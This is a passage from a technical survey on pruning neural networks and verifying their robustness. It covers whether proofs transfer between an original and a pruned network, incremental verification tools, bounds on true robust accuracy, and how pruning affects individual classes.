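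The example neuron shows how. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the score of the correct class is the neuron's output h, and the score of the wrong class is always 0.003. The original neuron has weights (0.6, −0.3, 0.05, −0.05) and bias −0.085, and the pruned copy lacks the two small weights. In the box around (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the pruned copy's output never falls below 0.005, so the pruned classifier is provably robust there. Now take x′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), a corner of the box. The pruned copy computes

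0.24 − 0.15 − 0.085 = 0.005

and still picks the correct class. The original computes

0.24 − 0.15 + 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.085 = −0.005,

so h = 0 and the wrong class wins.

Pruning can also make a robust network vulnerable. Suppose instead that h is the score of the wrong class, the correct class has a constant score of 0.2, and only the weight of −0.05 is pruned. The original network is robust because its output never exceeds 0.195, but the pruned copy's output can reach 0.215, above the correct class's 0.2.

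Counterexamples are easy to transfer, because running the other network once shows whether the input fools it too. Proofs have no such shortcut.

### Deploying the pruned network or bounding the difference

The simplest solution is to deploy the pruned network, so that the proof covers the network in use, though this network may be less accurate and robust than the original. Verification must be run on the final version. If an engineer fine-tunes the network again or rounds its weights to eight bits after verification, the result is a new network that the proof does not cover.

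If the original has to stay in service, lossless removal keeps the proofs valid for it, but it usually removes far fewer neurons. An engineer who wants to prune more can instead bound the difference between the two networks. Let f be the original and g the pruned network, and suppose that |f_k(x′) − g_k(x′)| ≤ δ for every class k and every x′ in the box. Then

f_c − f_k ≥ (g_c − δ) − (g_k + δ) = (g_c − g_k) − 2δ.

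If the verifier proves that the pruned network scores the correct class more than 2δ above every other class everywhere in the box, the original network is also robust there. This condition is stronger than robustness alone, so images with small margins cannot be certified this way.

In the first example, the pre-activations of the two networks differ by 0.05·(x₃ − x₄), which is at most 0.01 in the box. The wrong class has the same score in both, so a margin of more than 0.01 in the pruned network would be enough for the proof to carry over to the original network. The pruned network's smallest margin is 0.005 − 0.003 = 0.002, so the proof does not carry over.

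### Checking two networks in one program

A verifier can find δ by putting both networks into one MILP. Each network has its own variables and constraints, but both read the same input variables x′. The joint program can answer questions of different strictness:

- To test exact equality, the solver maximises and minimises f_k − g_k for every output k. The networks agree if every result is 0, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.
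- To test agreement within a tolerance, it checks that all these differences lie between −δ and δ. It can stop as soon as its bounds settle this.
- To test whether the networks always pick the same class, it looks for an input that f puts in class a and g in a different class b. With ten classes, there are 90 such pairs.

The comparison is much tighter when it accounts for both neurons receiving the same input. In the example, the neurons' ranges alone, [−0.005, 0.195] and [0.005, 0.185], would allow a difference of up to 0.19, but the true limit is 0.01.

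The drawback is that the joint program contains the binary variables of both networks. Comparing the MNIST classifier of Xiao and colleagues before and after small-weight pruning this way would require about 1,008 binary variables, while verifying the original directly would require about 505.

The extra variables may not help with the same-class test. Once the verifier has proved that the pruned network assigns class c to every input in the box, the two networks agree on the whole box exactly when the original also assigns c to every input in it. Checking this is the robustness query on the original network, which pruning was meant to avoid.

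Checking the original and pruned networks together makes sense when they are so similar that the solver can bound their difference with little branching, or when one check can be reused for many queries. A reusable check has to cover a larger input domain, where more neurons are unstable.

### Removing neurons within an allowed error

Lahav and Katz, in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, avoid part of the doubling by testing one neuron at a time. The layers before the neuron are the same in both versions, so their query duplicates only the network from that neuron on. One copy keeps the ReLU and the other replaces it with a linear function. Marabou then searches for an input on which the copies differ a chosen number of layers later or give different classifications.

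This method finds removable neurons that are not stable. Sometimes a neuron's effect cancels out in a later layer, or the neuron only adds to the lead of a class that would win anyway. In an example from the paper, two classes score 1.3 and 0.3 on one input with the neuron and 1.0 and 0.6 without it, and the winning class stays the same over the whole domain.

For neurons whose removal does change the output, Lahav and Katz choose the line with the smallest possible worst-case error. For a pre-activation between l and u, it is

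h = u·y/(u − l) − l·u/(2(u − l)),

and its largest error is −l·u/(2(u − l)). For the example neuron this is about 0.0024, half the error of the identity. They prove that the error already present in a neuron's input and the error from replacing its ReLU simply add up, so they can keep a running bound on the output error while they remove neurons.

On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, including always active neurons raised the share of neurons removed over the whole input domain only slightly, from NNSimplify's 4% to 4.2%. The table shows the effect of also removing neurons whose replacement causes a small error.

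| Error allowed per neuron | Neurons removed | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Lahav and Katz say these bounds are far from tight, but without tighter ones, a proof has to use them. At the largest allowance, the pruned network's margin would have to exceed 1,050 for a robustness proof to cover the original network.

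Splitting the input domain had a much larger effect. They divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 sub-domains, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each. In a random sample of 50 sub-domains, they removed 82.5% of the neurons on average, of which 70.2 percentage points were stable neurons and 12.3 were neurons that never affect the winning class. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, a reduction of up to 71%.

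A proof about one of these copies covers the original network only inside that copy's sub-domain, so a query whose input box crosses a border needs a separate proof for each sub-domain it overlaps. If neurons that never affect the winning class have also been removed from the copy, the proof covers only the winning class, not the scores.

The preparation is slow. After the quick tests, about 5% of the neurons, or 15 per sub-domain, still needed a Marabou query with a four-hour limit. If all of these queries timed out in every sub-domain, they would take more than 200 years of machine time. Neurons that can be removed individually may not be removable together, and removing them together succeeded in only 75% of the sub-domains checked. The method is impractical for images, since splitting each MNIST pixel's range in half would give 2⁷⁸⁴ sub-domains.

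### Reusing the first proof's work

Sometimes both networks need a proof, for example when an engineer prunes in steps and wants to know how robust each version is. The verifier can then treat the steps of the first proof as guesses for the second, as long as it rechecks them on the new weights.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses search branches that end without a solution. Each one corresponds to a combination of active and inactive neurons that cannot produce a counterexample. Usually only some of these states are needed for the contradiction. For example, if a branch fixes three neurons but fixing the first as inactive already rules out a solution, the verifier keeps only that state. The result is a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that becomes satisfiable if any one is dropped.

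For the compressed network, the verifier checks each core from the original proof with the new weights. If a core still has no solution, the verifier can skip every branch that contains it. Otherwise, it searches those branches again. In the best case, every core still has no solution, and the new proof needs little more than one linear program per core.

The tests used quantised ACAS Xu networks and eight MNIST networks with at most 200 hidden neurons and 20% of their connections pruned. On ACAS Xu, at least 90% of the cores remained valid in every case, and verification was 14.1 times faster on average. On the pruned networks, 47.2% of the cases kept at least 80% of their cores, but 16.7% kept less than 20%. Verification of the pruned networks was 9.2 times faster on average, though three cases were much slower than starting from scratch.

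Li and Li measured the speedups against their own solver, which combines a logic solver with linear programs. They concede that its overall performance may not be satisfactory, so the speedups are weak evidence of how much reuse would help a modern GPU verifier.

A verifier must recheck the cores before reusing them on the original network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse similar combinations without rechecking them, but their proof that this is safe assumes that both queries concern the same network. In the pruned example network, the neuron can never be inactive in the box. If a verifier assumed the same of the original network without checking, it would skip the branch that contains the misclassified input (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). In a larger network, this mistake could lead to a false proof.

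Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the whole search tree. Their tool, IVAN, starts the new search from the ends of the old tree's branches, after removing splits that barely improved the bounds. It also gives priority to splitting the neurons that helped most the first time. IVAN requires both networks to have the same neurons, so it can handle zeroed weights but not deleted neurons.

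Across five image classifiers, IVAN was 1.87 to 4.43 times faster than verifying from scratch when the weights were quantised to 16 bits, but only 1.25 to 2.02 times faster with 8-bit weights, which differ more from the originals. Reusing the tree without IVAN's other changes made one 8-bit network slower to verify.

The paper also proves how large a change the old tree can absorb, for the case where only the last layer changes. Let ‖E‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, m the margin of the old proof and η the largest length of the vector entering the last layer. For a query comparing two classes, the old tree still works if

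‖E‖ ≤ m / (√2·η).

Zeroing 100 weights of size 0.01 gives ‖E‖ = 0.1, so with η = 5 the old proof would need a margin of at least 0.71. For a given number of zeros, magnitude pruning keeps ‖E‖ as small as possible.

### How much pruning reuse can survive

The most direct measurements come from *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022). Its tool, FANC, speeds up the incomplete verifier DeepZ when there are many queries about one image. In the pruning tests, an attacker may change any 2 × 2 block of pixels arbitrarily, which gives 729 queries per MNIST image.

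FANC stores a template, a box of values at an intermediate layer that the rest of the network provably maps to the correct class. For the pruned network, it adjusts the template and checks once that the remaining layers still map it to the correct class. The verifier then runs each query up to that layer. If the computed ranges lie inside the template, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the output.

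The table shows how many times faster DeepZ was with the templates, not counting the time to create them. Ugare and colleagues pruned only the fully connected layers of the convolutional networks.

| Weights removed | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
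| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

On MNIST, the gain vanished at 70 to 80% pruning for the fully connected network and at 90% for the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, some gain remained at 90%. With the time to create the templates included, verification was 1.36 to 1.73 times faster over all ten pruning levels.

The benefits of reuse and pruning partly overlap. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, removing 90% of the weights cut DeepZ's time without templates from 81 to 49 seconds per image, while its time with templates stayed between 41 and 45 seconds. Reuse therefore saved 7 seconds instead of 38. The exact verifiers that Guidotti and colleagues tested needed 90% pruning to improve much, and at that rate reuse no longer saved time on either MNIST network.

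An engineer can estimate in advance whether reuse will work. Ugare and colleagues run some images through both networks and record the largest relative difference between their values at any layer. Within one network, a larger difference generally meant a smaller speedup, but the difference at which the speedup disappears varies between networks. At a difference of 0.16, the speedup had almost vanished on the fully connected MNIST network but was still 1.48 times on the convolutional one.

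Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that templates can also slow verification down. Their formula for the speedup explains why. For a network with L layers and a template after layer k, it is

S = 1 / (1 + o − ρ(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the share of queries that the template catches and o is the time for creating and checking templates, as a share of the normal verification time. With seven layers, a template after the second and o = 0.1, the speedup is 2.5 if the template catches 99% of the queries and 1.3 if it catches half. At 10% the factor is 0.97, a slight slowdown.

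A template must contain the ranges of every query it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those queries is unstable in the template too. If different queries make different neurons unstable, the template becomes too imprecise to prove anything. Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that tries a few queries first and leaves templates out when they are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times faster on average than an existing template method on queries in which an attacker may change a limited number of pixels.

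## What pruning costs in accuracy and robustness

An engineer who deploys the pruned network, so that the proof covers the network in use, also has to live with whatever pruning did to it. Provable accuracy is a poor guide to the damage, because it can rise after pruning for three reasons:

- The verifier gets through each subproblem faster and finishes more queries within the time limit.
- The verifier's bounds are tighter, so it needs fewer subproblems to complete a proof.
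- The network is in fact robust on more images.

Faster proofs and tighter bounds are useful, but they can make it easy to miss a loss of robustness, and a network is safer to use only if it is more robust.

### Bounds on the true robust accuracy

A verifier with a time limit sorts N test images into three groups. It proves P of them robust, it shows that C of them are misclassified or have a counterexample, and it leaves T undecided. An undecided image may or may not be robust, so

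P/N ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (P + T)/N = 1 − C/N.

The lower bound is the provable accuracy. The share of images on which an attack algorithm fails is a second upper bound, and the smaller of the two upper bounds is the one to use. Xiao and colleagues report all these figures. The table covers their MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, with each measure added to the one above it, and their CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8/255.

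| Network | Upper bound from the attack | Upper bound from the verifier | Provable accuracy | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L1 penalty | 95.25% | 95.98% | 82.17% | 82.17–95.25% |
| MNIST, + small-weight pruning | 95.38% | 94.93% | 89.13% | 89.13–94.93% |
| MNIST, + ReLU pruning | 95.12% | 94.45% | 91.58% | 91.58–94.45% |
| MNIST, + penalty on unstable neurons | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% | 94.33–94.38% |
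| CIFAR-10, L1 penalty and both kinds of pruning | 31.28% | 33.46% | 7.09% | 7.09–31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, + penalty on unstable neurons | 26.78% | 22.74% | 20.27% | 20.27–22.74% |

The two pruning steps on MNIST raised provable accuracy by 9.4 points and certainly reduced timeouts. But the first three ranges all include 91.58% to 94.45%, so the three networks may have had the same true robust accuracy. The change in robustness could be anywhere from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 12.3. The attack broke almost the same number of images each time, which suggests that robustness changed little.

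Over the whole sequence, ordinary accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.94%, which increased the errors in 10,000 images by more than a quarter, from 83 to 106.

Xiao and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with the penalty on unstable neurons at a radius of 0.3. To estimate the neurons' ranges during training, they used their improved interval arithmetic for the first network and the plain version for the second. The true robust accuracy was between 80.68% and 81.70% for the first network and between 76.70% and 79.12% for the second. These accuracy ranges do not overlap, so the first network is more robust on these images, by at least 1.5 points.

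On CIFAR-10, the penalty on unstable neurons nearly tripled provable accuracy but probably made the network less robust. The upper bound on its true robust accuracy fell from 31.28% to 22.74%, and its accuracy under attack fell by 4.5 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in provable accuracy mainly to faster verification.

An attack alone can give a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. On the MNIST network whose robust accuracy lies between 80.68% and 81.70%, the attack failed on 92.05% of the images, so it missed counterexamples for at least 10% of the images. The best upper bound would count as non-robust every image for which either the attack or the verifier found a counterexample. Xiao and colleagues give only the total for each method, and the combined total may be larger than either.

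Other tests are needed to tell whether pruning makes subproblems faster to solve or tightens the bounds. If the verifier needs as many subproblems after pruning as before but takes less time, each subproblem has become faster to solve, as in Cacciola and colleagues' networks with two layers of 100. If an incomplete verifier, which does no search, proves more images robust after pruning, either its bounds are tighter or the network is more robust. Bounds alone can make a large difference. On the same pruned CIFAR-10 networks, Li and colleagues proved 47.2% of the images robust with interval arithmetic, 43.6% with CROWN and 50.1% with β-CROWN.

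### Ten networks for every pruning level

Most of the studies so far trained one network per setting, but *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (Le and Cao, 2026) trained ten. It used α,β-CROWN on small residual networks for MNIST and for a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the task is to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface.

They trained the ten networks per dataset from different random seeds, with ordinary rather than adversarial training, and stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the frost images. From each network they made eight pruned versions by removing the smallest 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% of the convolutional weights, which make up more than 98% of all the weights. They then retrained each version until it regained that accuracy. Including the unpruned originals, this gave 90 networks per dataset.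 The verifier ran on a quarter of an Nvidia H100 GPU, with a limit of five minutes for each of 100 images per network.

The table shows how many of the 100 images the verifier solved, as the mean and standard deviation over ten networks.

| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.006 | MNIST, ε = 0.007 | MNIST, ε = 0.008 | Frost, ε = 0.0003 | Frost, ε = 0.0006 | Frost, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
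| none | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 62.1 ± 5.9 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 11.8 ± 13.1 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 62.9 ± 7.0 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 63.3 ± 5.3 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 65.3 ± 2.8 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 63.8 ± 5.7 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

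Le and Cao conclude that light pruning of about 40% is best for MNIST and heavy pruning of 70 to 90% is best for the frost images, although they tested nothing above 80%. Their stopping rule kept mean accuracy between 99.42% and 99.47% on MNIST and between 84.2% and 84.5% on the frost images.

Most of the gains are too small for the data to support. At ε = 0.007 on MNIST, removing 40% of the weights added 5.4 solved images, but the standard error of that difference is about 12.5. The clearest gain is on the frost images at the smallest radius, where removing 70% of the weights added 4.8 solved images with a standard error of 2. This is weaker evidence than it would be alone, because it is the best of 48 comparisons on that dataset. At the two largest frost radii, the unpruned networks did as well as or slightly better than any pruned ones.

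The harm on MNIST is much better supported. With 80% of the weights removed, the verifier solved 37.7 fewer images at ε = 0.007, a drop of nearly four times the standard error. The frost networks showed no such drop, so the two datasets seem to tolerate different amounts of pruning, though the best ratios remain uncertain.

The heavily pruned MNIST networks may have become less robust or only harder to verify. Le and Cao call the count both "properties proven" and "instances solved", and they do not say how many of the remaining images timed out and how many had counterexamples. The pruned networks also received more training than the unpruned ones.

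The radii are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The largest frost radius is less than a quarter of that, so the box contains no 8-bit image other than the original. Le and Cao write that their proofs demonstrate trustworthiness where lives or a billion-dollar mission are at stake, but proofs at these radii fall far short of supporting that claim.

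### Gains under adversarial and certified training

Li and colleagues make the largest claims for pruning. They report that it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 8.2 percentage points under certified training and 24.5 under adversarial training. In the abstract of the published version, from 2023, they give both gains as percentages and mistakenly attribute the first to standard training. Besides the weight-pruning methods already described, they tested random pruning and two methods that remove whole channels (groups of neurons that share their weights), one of which is the batch-normalisation scale pruning covered earlier.

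The table gives the method with the highest provable accuracy for each dataset and kind of training. The radius is 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 2/255 on the other datasets. Li and colleagues added the stability penalty, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Dataset and training | Best method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | magnitude + stability penalty | 85.2% → 81.2% | 81.2% → 74.9% | 1.5% → 41.5% |
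| SVHN, adversarial | HYDRA | 94.8% → 91.2% | 89.2% → 82.7% | 2.0% → 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | batch-normalisation scale | 82.4% → 56.9% | 68.6% → 49.6% | 1.5% → 26.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, certified | HYDRA + stability penalty | 77.2% → 81.5% | not given | 68.8% → 74.2% |
| SVHN, certified | magnitude + stability penalty | 76.3% → 86.0% | not given | 62.0% → 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | magnitude + stability penalty | 54.1% → 62.2% | not given | 43.0% → 51.2% |

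Under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, pruning raised verified accuracy by 24.5 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 25.5 points and accuracy under attack by 19. The true robust accuracy was between 1.5% and 68.6% before pruning and between 26.0% and 49.6% after it. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that robust accuracy fell, but it very probably did, since the same attack succeeded much more often on the pruned network.

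With certified training, by contrast, the gain in robustness looks real. Verification averaged less than 9 seconds per image in each of these experiments. If every undecided image uses the full 300-second limit, at most 3% of the images can have been undecided. The unpruned CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy was then at most 46%, below the pruned network's provable accuracy of 51.2%. The same argument works for the other two datasets, but it would fail if the verifier stopped early on many images, as α,β-CROWN sometimes does when its bounds are very loose.

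These gains started from a low baseline, however. Li and colleagues used a small network because exact verification of anything larger did not fit into 24 GB of graphics memory, and they acknowledge that others reached much better results with larger networks. The gains were also smaller at 8/255, where magnitude pruning raised provable accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%, and adding the stability penalty brought it to 31.5%.

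#### The explanation by neuron stability

Li and colleagues explain the gains mainly by neuron stability. They measure a neuron's instability by −l·u, which is exactly twice the area of the triangle in the relaxed program. For the example neuron with the range [−0.005, 0.195] it is about 0.001, and for a neuron with the range [−0.1, 0.1] it is 0.01. Their penalty during training adapts the one from Xiao and colleagues:

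−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²),

where γ is the neuron's batch-normalisation scale. Take a neuron with l·u = −0.25. Its penalty is about −0.64 if γ = 1 and 0 if γ = 0.5, so training pushes harder on unstable neurons that matter less to the network.

The falling share of unstable neurons fits this explanation and also accounts for the losses. If every neuron became stable, the network would be linear over the box, and linear functions classify images poorly.

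Lower instability does not guarantee better results. The original penalty of Xiao and colleagues gave lower instability than the new one but worse results, with 46.3% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 under certified training, compared with 50.1% for plain magnitude pruning. Li and colleagues think the original penalty interferes with batch normalisation and so with training itself. Their measure is also flawed because they average −l·u over all neurons, including stable ones, for which it is negative. The average can therefore fall just because stable neurons move further from zero, which does not help the verifier.

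### When pruning weakens a network

Zeroing weights limits how strongly a network can react to a change in its input, but it also leaves the network less able to tell classes apart. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, use a known guarantee that contains both effects. If Lₖ is the fastest rate at which f_c − f_k can change near x, no perturbation smaller than

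min over k of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / Lₖ

can change the class, as long as it stays within the region for which Lₖ holds. They prove that an upper bound on the expected value of Lₖ falls as more weights become zero at random. But heavy pruning shrinks the numerator as well. Suppose a network has a score difference of 2 and a rate of 10, which guarantees a radius of 0.2. If pruning lowers these to 1.8 and 6, the radius grows to 0.3. If further pruning lowers them to 0.6 and 4, it drops to 0.15.

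Their experiments on normally trained networks show this rise and fall. They also tested two very sparse MNIST networks published by others. A convolutional network with 99% of its weights removed classified 67.9% of images correctly under a simple one-step attack, compared with 78.9% for its dense original, and the average change needed to fool it fell from 2.72 to 1.74. A fully connected network with 98% of its weights removed did better than its original against the one-step attack, but the average change needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11, so testing with a single attack can be misleading.

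Ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of lost robustness. Guo and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that makes more neurons output zero. When the share of neurons before the last layer that output zero rose from 76% to 95%, accuracy under attack fell from 39.9% to 21.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.27% to 97.96%.

Adversarially trained networks can lose robustness as well as accuracy. *HYDRA* (2020), which introduced the method of that name, compares small convolutional networks trained from scratch at different sparsities. A network with 75% of its weights missing kept 74% of its dense counterpart's robustness against a stronger attack and 79% against a weaker one. Robustness fell faster than ordinary accuracy. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly, but still faster than accuracy.

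Some studies find that pruning improves robustness. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed filters and layers from convolutional networks trained only on ordinary images and found that the pruned networks resisted several attacks better. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) compares a network with 80% of its weights removed to a dense one on two image collections that mix several visual styles. The sparse network was more robust at nearly every strength of two standard attacks, but the two networks were also trained differently, so sparsity may not explain all of the difference.

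The difference probably comes from how robust the network is before pruning. A network with ordinary training has little robustness to lose, and removing weights makes it less sensitive to input changes. Adversarial training uses the network's capacity to resist attacks, so pruning takes away some of the capacity it needs. Most verification experiments use adversarially trained networks, because a verifier can prove little about a network that is not robust.

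*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone never worsens a certified bound on how far small input changes can affect a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error. This doesn't guarantee that the pruned agent performs well, because an agent that ignored its input would satisfy the bound perfectly. Further training can also undo the gain in robustness. In tests on simulated walking robots, robustness rose until about 40% pruning on one robot, while on another it rose at first and then collapsed beyond 50%.

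### Pruning with robustness as an objective

Pruning can optimise for robustness directly. HYDRA learns a score for each weight by minimising the loss on attacked images, then keeps the weights with the highest scores. It can therefore keep a small weight if removing it would make the network less robust. *S2AP* (2025) also searches for scores that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

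*Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that pruning an adversarially trained network for ordinary accuracy alone made it fail badly under attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its method instead trains the pruned network to imitate the robust original, using only ordinary images. Under a strong attack, a large residual network pruned this way to a sixteenth of its size was more accurate than a small one with about as many weights that was adversarially trained from scratch. The difference was 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points on CIFAR-100.

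Adversarial pruning methods are hard to compare because their designs are complicated and their tests differ. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by when they prune and how they choose which weights to remove, and re-evaluates them on a common benchmark.

Keeping a network robust under attack preserves the upper bound on its provable accuracy, but the network must also be easy for a verifier to analyse. When Li and colleagues repeated a HYDRA experiment on SVHN with certified training, plain magnitude pruning gave higher provable accuracy than HYDRA. With 10% of the weights left, magnitude pruning reached 49.5% and HYDRA 48.6%. With 1% left, the figures were 47.5% and 44.1%. Combining a robustness objective with one for stable neurons therefore makes sense for verification, although HYDRA with the stability penalty had mixed results in the main experiments.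 On CIFAR-10 under adversarial training, the penalty raised provable accuracy from 23.5% to 25.0% but lowered accuracy under attack by seven points.

### Which classes and images lose most

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a few classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether pruning significantly changed its accuracy relative to the overall accuracy. They also counted the test images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' most common answer.

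| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by four percentage points, but nearly two thirds of the classes shifted relative to the average. Some classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The first row of pruned networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 50 of the 1,000 classes would cross the 5% significance threshold by chance. When the weights were stored with 16 bits, which barely changes a network, 58 classes and 2,019 images were flagged.

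The affected images tend to be hard. The unpruned network classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to look at 1,230 images, half of them affected. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The task required telling apart very similar things, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other corruptions.

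On CIFAR-10, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning affected only one of the ten classes at 30% and 50% sparsity, and two at 90%. They suspect the network had enough weights left for such a small task. Verification experiments use similar datasets but much smaller networks, so this result is only weak evidence that pruning is safe there. Some pruning rules could also harm single classes directly, as in the earlier example of a neuron that is active only for sevens.

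Classes differ before any pruning, too. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a gap of 6 points in robustness between the best and worst digits on MNIST, and gaps of up to 40 to 50 points on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The useful figure is therefore each class's change. *Balancing Act* (2023) defines an accuracy gap Δ_g for each group g, the dense network's accuracy on the group minus the sparse network's, and compares it with the gap Δ over all the data:

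ψ_g = Δ_g − Δ.

If overall accuracy falls by one point and accuracy on sevens by six, ψ for sevens is five points. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) attributes such differences to larger loss gradients or sharper curvature in the groups that lose more accuracy, and proposes a retraining method that largely removes the differences. ψ can also be calculated for provable accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Le and Cao report only overall figures.

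### What to report about a pruned network

Someone who publishes a pruned network and its proofs should give readers enough to separate easier verification from real robustness:

- The verifier, hardware, time limit and test images, identical before and after pruning.
- The number of images proved robust, the number refuted and the number undecided, instead of one count of solved queries.
- Accuracy under a strong attack, and the number of images that either the attack or the verifier broke.
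- Ordinary and provable accuracy for each class, with the number of images. A sample of 200 images from ten classes has about 20 per class, so a single image shifts a class by five points.
- Results for several random seeds, with the difference between each network and its own pruned version. The unpruned networks should get as much extra training as the pruned ones, and the choice of pruning level should rest on images outside the test set.

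The number of seeds needed to detect a difference between pruning levels depends on how much the networks vary. In Le and Cao's MNIST experiments at ε = 0.007, it would take about 250 networks per pruning level for a difference of five images to reach twice its standard error. Comparing each pruned network with its own original would probably reduce that number a good deal, because both start from the same training run.
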